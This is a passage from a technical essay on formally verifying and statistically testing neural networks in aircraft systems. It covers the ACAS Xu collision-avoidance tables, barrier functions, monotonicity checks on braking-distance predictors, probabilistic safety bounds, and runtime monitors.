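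Conventional measures of test coverage don't show whether a neural network has been tested thoroughly. For ordinary software, developers check that their tests have executed every part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage.

Developers can get reference answers by generating images in a simulator, where they choose the aircraft's position and so know the correct output for each image. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* to test an experimental Boeing system that follows the centreline of a runway. They searched the simulator for situations in which the system failed, identified the causes and retrained the network. This removed several kinds of failure, but a search that finds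 no more failures does not prove that none are left.

*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) applies the idea to formal proofs about landing. It represents the camera as a neural network that feeds images to the network controlling the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and angle as inputs instead of pixels, so its inputs are few and have a physical meaning. However, the images have only 16 × 16 pixels, and a proof covers only scenes that the camera model can produce, which would exclude a truck on the runway unless the model included trucks.

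### Whether the method needs machine learning

One could object that the method works only where nobody needed machine learning to find the function. Dynamic programming had already calculated the ACAS Xu table, and the networks added no knowledge about avoiding collisions. Christensen and colleagues describe their task as compressing a known function rather than generalizing from examples. Where learning is needed, as in recognizing runway signs, there is no reference to compare the network with.

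The objection is right that checking a network's full agreement with a table requires already having every answer. The network can still be useful because it is smaller than the table, as with the ACAS sXu networks, which are 2,600 times smaller than theirs. But this advantage only justifies using a network if no simpler method compresses the table equally well, and decision diagrams compress the ACAS Xu advisories equally well.

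Networks that replace a slow program are easier to justify. Airbus can spend months computing on the ground to prepare an estimate that a pilot needs within seconds. No list of the program's answers exists in advance, so the network must estimate values that nobody has calculated. Guaranteeing those values requires an additional fact about the program, such as that its output is monotonic.

The objection goes too far if it is meant to cover formal verification in general, because recognizing a good answer can be much easier than finding one. The condition for the emergency brake is an example, since it can confirm that a command is safe without identifying the best command. Barrier functions, which prove that a controlled system stays safe, are another. Such a function assigns a number to each state so that three conditions hold:

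- The number is positive in every permitted starting state.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.
- The controller never lets it fall from positive to negative.

A function that meets these conditions proves that the system can't reach an unsafe state. Many functions may meet them, and nobody has to know one beforehand, because a network can learn a new candidate. Given a model of how the system moves, a verification tool can then check the candidate completely.

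A condition can rule out specific failures even if it leaves most of the output unspecified. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, check whether a network that predicts braking distances is monotone. If it predicts a shorter distance for a higher speed, developers can tell that it is wrong without the reference program. The method calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where the property fails, and more computation narrows the gap between them. Passing this check doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, since a network that predicted 500 metres for every landing would also pass.

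### Guarantees without a complete reference

When developers can't check every input, they can test a random sample and calculate a statistical bound. The method in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* is designed for cases like the braking distance, where overestimates are safe. Ducoffe's slides report tests of the method in which an ordinary network underestimated the distance in 55% of cases. This is unsurprising because the network's small errors went in both directions.

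The researchers corrected this by adding a constant to every output. They ran the network on 181,000 new cases and chose the smallest constant that removed all the underestimates among them. An ordinary statistical test would be invalid here, since they had fitted the constant to the same cases. They therefore proved a bound that holds for every possible constant at once. With a confidence of $1 - 10^{-9}$, the probability of an underestimate is at most 4 in 10,000. For a network fixed in advance, 181,000 tests without a failure would give a limit of

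$$\frac{\ln 10^9}{181{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4},$$

so the freedom to choose the constant afterwards probably accounts for much of the difference. The correction also made the estimates less accurate. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to 94, even with a training method designed to keep the constant small.

This bound needs no assumption about the network or the reference program, but it allows some failures and doesn't identify them. It also applies only to landings drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. If the developers sample all conditions evenly and real landings are concentrated in conditions where the network is weak, the network will underestimate more often than the bound suggests.

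Proofs of local robustness don't need a reference. For an image of a sign, such a proof shows that slightly changing a few pixels can't make the network mistake it for a different sign. But the network's original answer may be wrong, and a network that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust. Each proof also covers only inputs close to one particular input.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* extends such results to inputs that nobody has tested. The method uses one random sample to derive a lower bound on the robustness of new inputs, which holds with high probability. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so the method can be used even when there are too many possible images to list. It shows that the network's answers are probably stable, but it doesn't prove that they are stable or show that they are correct.

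Developers can also postpone part of the check until the system is running, using a runtime monitor that triggers a fallback when something goes wrong. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies this to learned certificates such as barrier functions. Proving a certificate's conditions for every state in advance can take too long, whereas a monitor only has to check the states the system encounters. The monitor can't show before the flight that the certificate is valid everywhere. If it detects a problem, the aircraft also needs enough time to react and a fallback that is safe in that situation. The hybrid controller for ACAS Xu has both because its check module consults the safety net first.
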